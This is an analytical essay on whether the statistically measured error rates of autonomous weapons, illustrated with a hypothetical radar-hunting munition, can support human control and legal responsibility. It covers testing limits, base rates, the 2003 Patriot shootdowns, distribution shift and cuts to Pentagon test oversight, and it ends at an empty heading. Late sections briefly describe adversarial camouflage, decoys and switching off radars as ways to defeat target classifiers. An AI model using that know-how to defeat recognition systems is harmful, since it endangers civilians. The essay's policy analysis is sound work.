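# Can probabilistic predictability of autonomous weapons support human control and legal responsibility?

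## What does it mean to say that an autonomous weapon is predictable?

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, used nearly the same definition in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019). The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), in which states discuss these weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, provisionally agreed on a close variant in its *Rolling text* (2025). A weapon needs no artificial intelligence to meet either definition. The ICRC noted that existing autonomous weapons generally ran on simple rules, such as comparing a sensor signal with a stored signature.

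The user of an autonomous weapon chooses a description of targets, and the weapon's sensors and software later match objects to that description. At activation, therefore, the user does not know which object the weapon will strike, when it will strike or exactly where. By contrast, someone who fires a guided missile at a bridge chooses the target and place before launch, even though the missile may take minutes to arrive and may miss.

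This matters more in practice for some weapons than for others. A gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles fires within seconds, at something close by, and usually over open water. A loitering weapon, a cross between a missile and a drone, can circle for a long time before it finds anything to attack. The ICRC cites a 2017 count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute of 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting, of which 49 met the ICRC's definition. Most autonomous weapons at that time stayed in one place, attacked only objects and had a human supervisor. This information is now several years old. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that militaries are building autonomous functions into more of their systems, and that public information often doesn't show how far a human took part in a particular attack.

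The gap in the user's knowledge matters legally because international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, places three duties on attackers. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. Precautions require them to take all feasible care to spare civilians, for instance by verifying the target. A user who does not know what the weapon will strike has to meet these duties for a range of possible attacks at once.

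A hypothetical munition searches a fixed area for an hour and attacks air-defence radars. Its crew draws the boundary of the area, loads a library of radar signals and launches it. The munition circles, compares the signals it receives with the library, and dives at the source of a matching signal. The ICRC describes anti-radar loitering weapons that work in much this way. The crew knows what kind of object the munition is built to attack and how long it will search, but not which radar it will find or who will be beside it.

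The radar-hunting munition counts as autonomous under the GGE's draft even though the crew chose the target class, "air-defence radars". Under the draft, a weapon can be autonomous when a human operator sets the target parameters. A UN transcript records the Group's understanding that the characterization covers a system that itself determines which objects within a class to engage, as this munition does.

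### Predictability, reliability and understandability

A weapon can be predictable, reliable or understandable without being all three, although ordinary speech treats these properties as much the same. Predictability is how well a person can say in advance what a weapon will do, and with what effects, in a given use. Reliability is how consistently a weapon performs its intended function under stated conditions. Understandability is how well a person can grasp why a weapon does what it does.

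The fullest treatment of these ideas for weapons is Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a study published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). States had by then argued for years about "predictable" systems, but UNIDIR acknowledged in the study's press release, *Mystery Machines* (2020), that the word was still significantly ambiguous. Holland Michel preferred "understandability" to the engineers' term "explainability". Marijan (2025) explains in *Through a Glass, Darkly* that "understandability" also covers the capacity of the person trying to understand the system, so a weapon may be understandable to an engineer but not to the officer who has to launch it.

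Holland Michel also distinguished technical from operational predictability. Technical predictability concerns whether the system performs as it did before, in testing or in training. Operational predictability concerns whether its users can anticipate its actions in the intended setting. For example, a munition might match signals to its library in the field exactly as it did on the test range, and so be technically predictable, while its crew has very little idea what it will find over an unfamiliar valley.

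An anti-personnel landmine can be reliable and well understood while its effects remain unpredictable. The ICRC points out that a mine may detonate every time something heavy enough presses on it, and that anyone can understand why. But the person who lays it cannot say who will step on it, or in what year, and the indiscriminate effects of such mines led states to prohibit them by treaty in 1997. The person who launches the radar-hunting munition also cannot say exactly what it will hit or when, but the time, place and type of target are much more tightly limited.

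The ICRC uses this example to distinguish predictability in a "narrow" sense (knowing the process by which the system works) from predictability in a "broad" sense (knowing the outcome). This resembles Holland Michel's distinction, but the ICRC's narrow sense overlaps with understandability. A system whose process nobody can follow would be unpredictable in the narrow sense, yet it could still be technically predictable if it kept performing as it had in trials.

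Machine learning makes that combination of reliability and opacity a practical possibility. Suppose the manufacturer replaces the munition's signal library with a neural network, a program that has learned from recordings to tell one kind of radar from another. If it does well in repeated trials, the munition is reliable under the conditions of those trials. It is also opaque, because nobody can say which features of a signal lead the network to its answer. Without knowing that, people cannot easily tell which changes in the surroundings would make it fail. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) warns that an opaque identification system inside an autonomous weapon could lead to mistaken engagements that nobody foresaw, and perhaps nobody could have.

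A weapon can also be predictably unreliable. If a crew knows that a fuze often fails in severe cold, it can predict roughly what will happen on a cold night. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) distinguishes reliability from predictability for this reason, and Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, apply predictability to both correct and incorrect outcomes.

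Sources disagree about whether the user of a weapon needs to understand it or only to predict it. Marijan reports the philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood's view that commanders don't need explanations as long as they know when a system will work correctly and when it will not, and act on that knowledge. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, argued in a podcast that users need a sufficient understanding of a system because without it they lose predictability. The two positions seem to differ less than this suggests, because Wood's condition is demanding. Commanders can learn when an opaque system will work only by testing it, so their knowledge is limited to roughly the conditions tested. Marijan adds that, after an attack, investigators will need some explanation of what the system did to establish whether it malfunctioned or a person chose badly, however well anyone predicted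 its behaviour.

On any of these accounts, calling a weapon "predictable" without qualification tells us little. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, observe that predictability and understandability are not static or universally measurable, because both depend on the surroundings and the people involved. For example, an experienced crew over open desert may be able to anticipate what a munition will do when a new crew over a town cannot. *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) doubts that a focus on predictability will do much to reduce awful outcomes, partly because people can interpret such requirements in so many ways. That objection is fair when the term is unqualified, but weaker when a claim specifies who can anticipate which effects, in what setting and over how long a period.

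### Chance and ignorance

Part of the crew's uncertainty about the munition comes from chance variation. Electrical noise in the receiver distorts each signal slightly differently, so a borderline signal that produces a match on one pass may not produce one on the next. Even someone who knew everything about how the munition behaves in general would still see individual outcomes vary in this way.

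Another part is ignorance of facts that somebody could find out. For example, the crew may not know whether the radar at a civilian airfield inside the search area resembles a military one closely enough to set off an attack. This is a matter of fact rather than chance, and testing the weapon against a radar of the same model would give the crew good evidence.

Testing reduces ignorance about a weapon's error rate, but it does not reduce the scatter in results from one attack to the next. Each further trial narrows the range of plausible error rates, and statisticians express the remaining uncertainty as a confidence bound, the highest error rate still compatible with the results at a chosen level of confidence. A manufacturer who could repeat the trials for ever would learn exactly what share of the munition's attacks strike something other than an air-defence radar, but would still not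 know whether the next attack will be one of them. A better receiver might lower that share, but fitting one would change the weapon itself.

In the field, it is harder to distinguish chance from ignorance. The positions of enemy radars may look random to the crew, but the officers who placed them know where they are. Reconnaissance would help the crew locate them, but tests on a range would not. Much of what the ICRC calls unpredictability in the broad sense is this kind of ignorance, about the setting rather than the machine. The ICRC therefore recommends limits on the task, area and duration to make the consequences more predictable. A smaller search area, for example, contains fewer objects that the crew might not know about.

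Some ignorance is harder to reduce because nobody knows which test would expose it. In *Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel (2021) argues that autonomous systems depend on data from their surroundings, that war supplies such data in poor and changing forms, and that the resulting failures are inevitable yet impossible to anticipate. In a statement UNIDIR released with the study, he called the failure modes of these systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unforeseeable" may be too strong for a simple munition with a single type of target, since its designers can list many of the ways it could go wrong. The word fits better when a learned classifier is used in surroundings that its designers never sampled.

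### A frequency and a belief about one attack

Suppose that testing has gone well and the manufacturer can state the munition's error rate, the share of its attacks over a long series of trials that struck something other than an air-defence radar. This rate is a long-run frequency that describes the whole series. The commander has to decide on a single launch, at a particular place and time, that nobody will ever repeat, and can have only a degree of belief that it will strike the wrong target. The undated web essay *Predictability* similarly describes relative frequency as a natural way to understand probability when people can repeat an experiment and an unnatural one when repetition is impossible, and notes that the Bayesian alternative uses prior beliefs.

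The frequency of errors in trials should often guide a commander's belief about the next attack. A commander with no reason to think that tonight differs from the trials can reasonably be as confident as the test report suggests. Commanders usually know something more, though. If two commanders have the same report, but only one has heard that the airfield in the search area runs an old radar of a military type, that commander should be more worried than the report alone would justify. Both have read the report correctly, but they assign different probabilities to an error in the same attack. A stated probability of error is therefore only an input to the commander's judgement, and a person must still decide how the trials apply to the present case.

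The distinction also matters for people further up the chain of command. A commander may reasonably believe that each launch will very probably strike a radar and nothing else, while the minister who buys the whole stock of munitions may be almost certain that at least one launch will go wrong. These beliefs are consistent because the commander is considering a single attack and the minister is considering the whole series.

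### Control, legal responsibility and moral responsibility

Arguments about autonomous weapons often raise three questions together. The first is whether the people who use a weapon keep enough influence over what it attacks, which diplomats and campaigners discuss as human control. The second is whether a state or a person is legally responsible for a wrongful strike. The third is whether anyone deserves moral blame for it. A good estimate of the weapon's error rate may bear on all three questions, but in different ways.

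A crew that chooses an empty stretch of desert, limits the search to an hour and keeps a working means of calling the munition off has, by most standards, a fair degree of control. If the munition still hits a civilian vehicle because of a fault that no reasonable test would have revealed, it may well be that nobody is criminally responsible, despite the crew's control, because crimes generally require a guilty state of mind (mens rea), such as intent, knowledge or recklessness.

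A commander can also be legally responsible despite having little control. A commander who launches the munition over a city without knowing what it might find there has very little control over the result, and a prosecutor would hold that lack of control against the commander. Since poor control is sometimes the wrong itself, it would be odd if it always weakened the case for legal responsibility.

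Moral responsibility can differ from both. Planners might comply with every rule and still approve a long campaign knowing that a few of its attacks will probably kill bystanders. A court may find no breach, while the families of the dead and some philosophers think the planners bear some moral responsibility. Conversely, a state may owe compensation for a strike by its forces even though the soldier who launched it relied in good faith on a falsified test report and deserves no blame.

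These tensions remain when a probability is stated, and can become sharper. Spazian and colleagues describe a paradox of "known unknowns". It may not be possible to hold people responsible for harm from a technical fault they could not have specifically anticipated, yet the fact that all autonomous systems fail may itself be a basis for anticipating harm. An error rate makes that general expectation explicit. A commander can cite a low rate as some evidence of having taken care, but the same rate is evidence that the commander knew before the launch that the munition sometimes strikes the wrong thing.

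## How much can testing show about how often a weapon will err?

The error rate in a test report is estimated from a limited number of trials, and the number of trials limits how low a rate the manufacturer can justifiably claim. For the radar-hunting munition, the error rate is again the share of attacks that strike something other than an air-defence radar.

### What a clean series of trials shows

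Suppose the munition makes 100 trial attacks without an error. If its true error rate were 1%, each attack would have a 99% chance of going right, so the munition would pass this test about 37% of the time (0.99^100).

The confidence bound comes from the same reasoning. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

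p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a weapon makes no errors in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is roughly 3/n for large n, so 100 error-free trials give a bound of just under 3%. A bound of 1% takes 299 error-free trials, and a bound of 0.1% takes 2,995.

If the test allows for one error, showing an error rate of at most 1% takes 473 trials instead of 299, because the tester must calculate the chance of seeing at most one error rather than none. The tester also has to fix the number of trials in advance. Someone who plans 299 trials, sees one error and then extends the series to 473 gives the weapon two chances to pass. A weapon with a true error rate of 1% would then pass about 7.6% of the time, rather than the intended 5%.

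A 95% confidence level means that a weapon with an error rate at or above the bound would produce a result this good at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that the error rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound. The choice of 95% is a convention. Claiming an error rate of at most 1% takes 69 error-free trials at 50% confidence and 459 at 99%. In *Driving to safety*, a RAND Corporation study of self-driving cars, Kalra and Paddock (2016) note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components. A claim that a weapon errs "less than 1% of the time" therefore means little without its confidence level.

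All of these figures assume that the trials are independent and represent the intended use. If the munition flies past the same radar 299 times in one afternoon, the result is closer to one trial than to 299. The second assumption is harder to meet, partly because a program's answer to each input is either right or wrong, and its errors look random only because the inputs vary. Butler and Finelli (1993) made this point in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. On their account, a program's error rate holds only for a particular mix of inputs. In war, the enemy influences that mix.

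The bound also applies only to the version of the weapon that was tested. Engineers will usually want to correct any error they find, and the correction may introduce a new fault. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. If the manufacturer retrains the munition's neural network after 2,000 clean trials, those trials are still some evidence about the new version, but testers cannot simply add them to the next series.

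Repeated correction tends to make software better, but more and more slowly, because the faults that cause failures most often are found and fixed first. Littlewood and Strigini give data from tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

### Why very low rates are out of reach

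Civil aviation requires far lower rates than 1%, commonly fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation for airliners. Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to demonstrate a similar target, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. The expected wait for a single failure is more than 1.1 million years with one copy of the system on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They concluded that statistical methods cannot feasibly establish reliability at this level.

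Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion using Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer updates a prior belief about the failure rate with the test results. An observer who starts from a particular kind of complete ignorance, and then sees the software run for some time without failing, should give it only an even chance of running that long again without failing. Starting with a stronger belief can justify more confidence, but that confidence then comes mostly from the belief. Someone who wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours after only a thousand hours of testing must essentially believe in the million hours before testing begins.

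A manufacturer's good record gives only limited support for such a belief. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded in all n earlier projects. If nothing else is known about the method, the expected chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes, a long run by the standards of weapon procurement, this is 90%, which leaves an expected one-in-ten chance that the new product falls short.

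The same difficulty arises with self-driving cars. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock used the bound for a clean series and found that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the same fleet would need about 5 billion miles and 225 years to show the difference, and a test of that length would have only a 50% chance of succeeding. Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so a few million clean miles would be enough to show that the cars were no worse on those measures.

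These results concern error rates millions of times lower than 1%, so they don't prove that a weapon's error rate is impossible to measure. A large weapons programme could easily run 299 trials. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because designers accept more risk from faults in exchange for protection from the enemy. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, although doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. How far the classic results limit what testing can show about a weapon depends on how low an error rate people demand of it.

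Showing that a weapon errs less often than the people it replaces is much harder than showing that it errs rarely, and the comparison takes many trials even at modest error rates. Suppose human crews strike the wrong object in 1% of attacks and the munition does so in 0.8%. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing that the munition is better would take about 5,400 trials, again with only an even chance of success.

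### What simulation adds

A live trial of the munition destroys it, so testers who need thousands of trials will want to run most of them on a computer. The time required depends heavily on how often the system receives inputs in use and how fast testers can run them. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with ten inputs a second, tested at its normal pace, would need over a million years to meet their one-in-a-billion target. A system that received one input a month, and that testers could run at a tenth of a second per input, would need 16 days. A munition makes few attacks, so it may be more like the second system. Butler and Finelli warned that the 16-day figure is optimistic, since slow systems usually take longer to process each input and someone must also check each answer. A simulator removes part of the checking, because its designers decide which simulated signals come from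 military radars.

Simulated trials measure only the error rate in the simulator. Suppose the munition makes a million simulated attacks without an error, which bounds the simulated error rate at about three in a million. To apply that figure to the field, engineers need to compare real attacks with their simulated counterparts and find out how often the outcomes differ. If 299 live attacks all match the simulation, as many as 1% of real attacks could still end differently, so the bound on the real error rate is about 1%. The 299 live trials would have supported that bound without any simulator.

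Simulation lowers the upper bound on a weapon's real error rate only when we have other reasons to trust the simulator. Those reasons may be good for some parts of the simulation, such as how a radio signal weakens with distance, and poor for others, such as how an unfamiliar town looks to a camera.

Simulation is useful even when it cannot show how often a weapon will err. Engineers can find and remove faults before they use munitions in live trials, and they can study situations too rare or dangerous to stage, such as an attack near a working civilian airport. They can also use failures in the simulator to decide what to examine on the range. In a December 2025 report on weapons testing policy, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal departments for the US Congress, recommended iterative testing that includes digital twins, or virtual copies of real systems. The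 Pentagon agreed fully with seven of the report's 13 recommendations, agreed partly with five and rejected one. Members of the congressional armed services committees wrote in a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026) that the department had acted on none of the recommendations by 12 August 2026.

### Small rates over many attacks

An error rate that seems low for one attack can make an error likely over a campaign. If each attack has an independent probability p of error, the chance of at least one error in n attacks is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At a rate of 0.1% per attack, this is about 10% for 100 attacks and 63% for 1,000. So a commander can be confident about a single launch even though the minister who bought the stock expects at least one error across all the launches.

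The same arithmetic explains why aviation requires such low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Their rule for an observer with no prior knowledge of the failure rate also applies, roughly, to a series of attacks. If the munition has completed 1,000 trials without an error, it has about an even chance of completing the next 1,000 attacks without one. To raise that chance to 95%, the manufacturer would need about 19,000 error-free trials, or 19 for every attack the military plans.

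It also matters whether the error rate is measured per object assessed or per flight. The munition compares every signal it receives with its library, and most of the signals over a populated area may come from civilian equipment. Suppose it wrongly matches 0.1% of the civilian transmitters it assesses, and assesses 200 of them in an hour's search. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful match is about 18% per flight. The manufacturer could still truthfully advertise an error rate of 0.1% per object assessed.

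### Errors that come together

Independent errors are often a poor assumption for weapons that run identical software. Suppose a certain kind of weather distorts radar signals on one day in a hundred, and 10% of the munition's attacks go wrong on those days and none on other days. If attacks are spread evenly over the year, the average error rate is still 0.1% per attack, so a reader given only the average could not tell this munition from one whose errors are independent.

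Suppose the military makes 1,000 attacks in a single day. If errors are independent, it should expect about one error, with a 37% chance of none and around a 0.4% chance of five or more. With the weather fault, there is a 99% chance of no errors and a 1% chance of about 100, a disaster that independent errors would practically never produce. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one fault makes many identical systems fail together.

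A large test can also miss a common-mode fault. Suppose a munition errs only in weather that occurs one day in a hundred, and then in about one trial in ten. If the manufacturer carries out all 2,995 trials on one day, there is a 99% chance that the weather is normal and the munition passes without an error. To have a 95% chance of testing on at least one bad day, the testers need 299 separate days, and they need about 29 trials on the bad day to have a 95% chance of seeing an error. Knowing in advance that weather might matter would save most of this effort, because the testers could wait for the right weather or simulate it. If an enemy can create the harmful condition at will, for example with a decoy, a frequency such as one day in a hundred is no longer meaningful.

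Installing two different classifiers and letting the munition attack only if both identify a military radar may reduce errors by less than the classifiers' individual error rates suggest. If each wrongly matches 1% of civilian signals and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on only 0.01%. An experiment on ordinary software by Knight and Leveson, described by Butler and Finelli, gives reason to doubt that the gain would be so large. In the experiment, 27 separately written versions of one program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

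Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version of a program fails on an input, a separately developed version is more likely to fail on it too. The experiments they cite suggest that using separately developed versions improves reliability, but by much less than if the versions failed independently. Two neural networks trained on the same recordings could well share more weaknesses than two programs written by separate teams, since neither network will have been trained on any radar missing from the recordings.

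### Who checks the tests

The trial counts are only as reliable as the records behind them. Suppose a munition has a true error rate of 1%, and its manufacturer runs the 299-trial series ten times, intending to submit an error-free series if it gets one. The chance of getting at least one is about 40%. An outside tester who sees all ten series would not be misled by an error-free one, and could also check whether the trials took place on enough different days and against the right objects.

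Even careful testers may have few standards to apply to machine learning. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue that current certification procedures grew out of conventional systems and offer little clarity on measures specific to AI. Their example is a weapon that was trained on data from many landscapes but validated only in temperate Europe. Repeatedly adjusting it to do well in those trials may make it perform worse elsewhere, including in places its training data covered. This is a position paper and the example is hypothetical, but the mechanism, called overfitting, is well known in machine learning.

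In the United States, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is responsible for independent checking of this kind, and the director's office oversees the testing of major weapons, autonomous or not. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over weapons that had not worked properly. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to reduce its civilian staff to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office had 126 civilian positions at the time, 106 of them filled. In his memorandum, Hegseth described some of the office's functions as redundant and estimated savings of $300 million a year.

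GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*, an audit published on 30 June 2026, found that the changes had left the office less able to oversee testing. Civilian positions had recovered only to 45 by January 2026. The number of weapon programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some of that drop reflects programmes that had finished testing, merged or ended, rather than a loss of scrutiny. The remaining staff told GAO that they each had more programmes, some in fields they did not know well.

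Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the gaps in expertise included electronic warfare, which covers radar-hunting munitions. The office also closed a directorate that worked on emerging technologies, among other subjects. As of February 2026, it was overseeing only 15 of the roughly 110 efforts under a procedure for fielding weapons quickly, and staff feared that the armed services might use that procedure to avoid testing requirements.

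Much of this evidence comes from people whose own office had suffered the cuts, and Military Times notes that GAO identified a risk but did not confirm that any weapon had reached troops with an undetected problem. On the other side, Hegseth said in November 2025 that the Pentagon meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", and troops who wait years for a weapon face dangers that earlier delivery might have reduced. But fewer independent trials leave a higher upper bound on a weapon's error rate, and for an autonomous weapon some of that extra risk falls on civilians near the target.

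Congress has pushed back, so far with limited effect. Its defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. Within 60 days of a 2026 spending law, the office was also supposed to tell lawmakers how the reorganisation had affected testing, but it had not done so by May 2026. In the August letter, the committee members wrote that all of the office's unclassified annual reports were missing from its website as of 31 July. They asked the Pentagon to restore the reports, which had let the public read the office's findings on whether major weapons worked.

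## Why does a weapon's error rate change between the test range and the battlefield?

Even thousands of well-run trials measure a weapon's error rate only for the objects and conditions on the test range. On a battlefield, real targets may be rarer, objects may look different, and an enemy may try to make the weapon fail.

### How many of the objects are targets

Suppose the radar-hunting munition's classifier detects 95% of air-defence radars and mistakes 1% of other objects for them. Over many flights, it assesses 10,000 objects in each of two areas that differ only in how many of those objects are radars.

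| | Area with 50 radars | Area with 5,000 radars |
|---|---|---|
| Radars flagged | about 47 | 4,750 |
| Other objects flagged | about 100 | 50 |
| Share of flagged objects that are radars | 32% | 99% |

The classifier performs identically in both areas. The difference comes from the base rate, the share of all the objects that are radars.

In both areas, the munition wrongly flags 1% of the objects it should spare. But if it attacks everything it flags, 68% of its attacks are wrongful in the first area and 1% in the second. A commander cannot work out the share of wrongful attacks from this 1% error rate without an estimate of the base rate.

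A match multiplies the odds that an object is a radar by 95, the 95% detection rate divided by the 1% rate of false matches. In the first area the odds start at 1 to 199, so a match raises them to 95 to 199, a 32% probability. For 99% of the flagged objects there to be radars, the manufacturer would have to cut the rate of false matches to about one in 21,000. Showing this at 95% confidence would take roughly 62,000 trials on objects other than radars with no false matches.

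The munition is therefore predictable in the second area, where the crew can be nearly sure what a flagged object is, and unpredictable in the first. This difference doesn't depend on machine learning. What a radar-seeking munition hits depends on what else is transmitting nearby, even if the munition itself works in a simple way. Simmons-Edler and colleagues say that the Harpy, an Israeli munition of this type that entered service in the late 1980s, behaves predictably because its tracking functions are simple, which is fair as a description of how it works.

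### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In March a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado, destroying the aircraft and killing its crew of two. Two days later, SpaceNews reports, a battery locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired on it. The following week a Patriot missile struck a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

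The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, nevertheless judged the Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. They certainly stopped eight and probably stopped the ninth. But coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights over the same period, or by the board's figure 4,000 friendly aircraft for each enemy missile. With about 60 batteries in the field, the board estimated that Patriots might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could cause a death.

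The error rate calculated from the board's numbers varies greatly depending on what one counts. Two shoot-downs work out to about one per million possible observations, or one per 20,000 flights. But if the nine missiles and two aircraft were all that the Patriots engaged, 18% of their engagements were wrong.

Besides the base rate, a Patriot battery's error rate depended on equipment outside the battery. US Central Command blamed the Tornado shootdown on a failure in the aircraft's transponder, the device that answers a radio query about whether an aircraft is a friend, and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The Defense Science Board found that the friend-or-foe system had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises, and that the links between Patriot and other air-defence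 systems were too weak to share target information. Tests of the Patriot's own radar and missiles could not have measured these failures.

The board was cautious about causes because the data were often insufficient to settle them. But it criticised the Patriot's largely automatic operation and the training of crews to trust the software, both of which suited heavy missile attacks rather than the conditions crews met in Iraq. It recommended more control by operators. Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's operational testing, argued from the base rate in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. He said almost any aircraft in the area was friendly because the coalition controlled the skies, so if Patriots could not tell an aircraft from a missile, they needed much more restrictive rules for opening fire.

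More human involvement might not have prevented the shootdown. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), operators at two batteries and a command centre all misidentified the F/A-18. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* describes a similar mistake in December 2024, when a US Navy ship took an American fighter over the Red Sea for a Houthi missile and shot it down.

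### When the surroundings look different

The example of the two areas assumed that the classifier's rates of 95% and 1% stayed the same everywhere, but in practice they change too. Engineers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those in which it is used. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several kinds. In a covariate shift, the inputs change, as when a vision system trained on daytime pictures has to work at night. In a label shift, the mix of classes changes while each class looks the same, as with the two areas above. In a concept shift, the inputs stay the same but the right answer changes. For example, if an army hands an old air-defence radar to a civilian airport, the signal is identical but the munition should now ignore it.

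Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that weapons built on machine learning need separate rules, partly because of such shifts. The rules would cover systems that cannot function without machine learning, carry its particular risks, and help to select targets or apply force, even if a human makes the final decision. One of those risks is brittleness, a rapid loss of performance outside the training data, sometimes because of a change that a person would consider irrelevant. Recent experiments on image recognition show how large the loss can be, although none tested a weapon in service.

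In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a neural network to distinguish 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images. The training images showed two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. The network correctly identified 96.8% of vehicles in new images of those scenes, but only 22.8% when the same 40 types appeared in factory, urban and woodland scenes. Random guessing would be correct 2.5% of the time.

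To find the reason, Shaya then blanked out parts of the images. When the training and test images came from the same scenes, a network given only the background still identified 63.3% of the vehicles correctly. On an older benchmark of ten military vehicles, the figure was 73.3%. The networks had evidently learned to associate each vehicle with the ground around it. These associations reduced accuracy in new scenes, where removing the background raised it from 22.8% to 30.8%. A network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more. The study is a preprint by one author and tests only a few networks, but earlier work had found the same background effect in the military benchmark.

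Accuracy also fell as the radar's downward viewing angle moved further from those used in training. With the number of training images held constant, it averaged 57% when the angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

*Multiple Distribution Shift* (Ngu, Taparia and colleagues, 2025), a study with funding from the US Army and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, found a similar drop caused by weather. The researchers generated drone images of a simulated city and trained a detector on clear weather only. In clear weather, the detector found 62% of the objects, and 75% of its detections were correct. On the hardest of three test sets with mixed bad weather, it found 14% of the objects, and 16% of its detections were correct. Detectors trained on snow, dust, rain, fog or falling leaves did better on that set but still found only about a quarter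 of the objects.

A change of country can also alter which system is best. Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026), in *SULAND_v2*, trained 35 versions of landmine detectors on photographs from Italy and tested them on photographs from the United States. Every detector lost accuracy. On a standard accuracy scale from 0 to 1, the best detector in Italy fell from 0.908 to 0.470, while another fell only from 0.880 to 0.799.

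The same experiment shows that a distribution shift need not raise the share of wrongful attacks. One detector found 76% of the mines in Italy and only 36% in the United States, yet the share of its detections that were correct rose from 91% to 98%. Missing that many mines would be disastrous for a clearance team, but a weapon with the same fault would mostly fail to attack targets, which is bad for the user but not for bystanders.

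Some apparent failures come from errors in the test. In the original version of the landmine data, the labels of the two mine types were swapped in the American images. Correcting the swap raised the American scores of one family of detectors by about 25 percentage points. The detectors still did worse than in Italy, but the gap was much smaller than it had been with the faulty labels.

### An enemy who chooses the conditions

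The enemy can look for conditions that make the weapon fail and then create them. The simplest way is to alter the base rate. If air-defence crews in the first area switch off 45 of their 50 radars, the classifier will perform exactly as it did on the range and still mistake about 100 other objects for radars, but only about 5% of the objects it flags will be targets.

The enemy can also attack the classifier with adversarial patterns, which are designed to make a recognition system fail. *VFACamou* (2026) describes wearable camouflage that looks natural to human observers but significantly reduced detection of people from drones in tests on eight detectors. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) reports good results with patterns that can be printed and put on real vehicles.

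Distribution shift also makes it harder to design patterns that deceive a weapon's software. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples* says that earlier methods worked poorly in the physical world, and *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) warns that camouflage developed in simulation may not carry over to real scenes. An enemy who knows little about the software may therefore find it hard to deceive.

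Camouflage makes a weapon miss a lawful target. A decoy that draws an attack is more dangerous to civilians, for example when a transmitter near their homes imitates a military radar. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists adversarial patterns and electronic jamming among the interference that a radar recognition system should withstand. Testers can measure how often known tricks succeed, but they cannot test tricks that have not been invented.

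### Updates and learning

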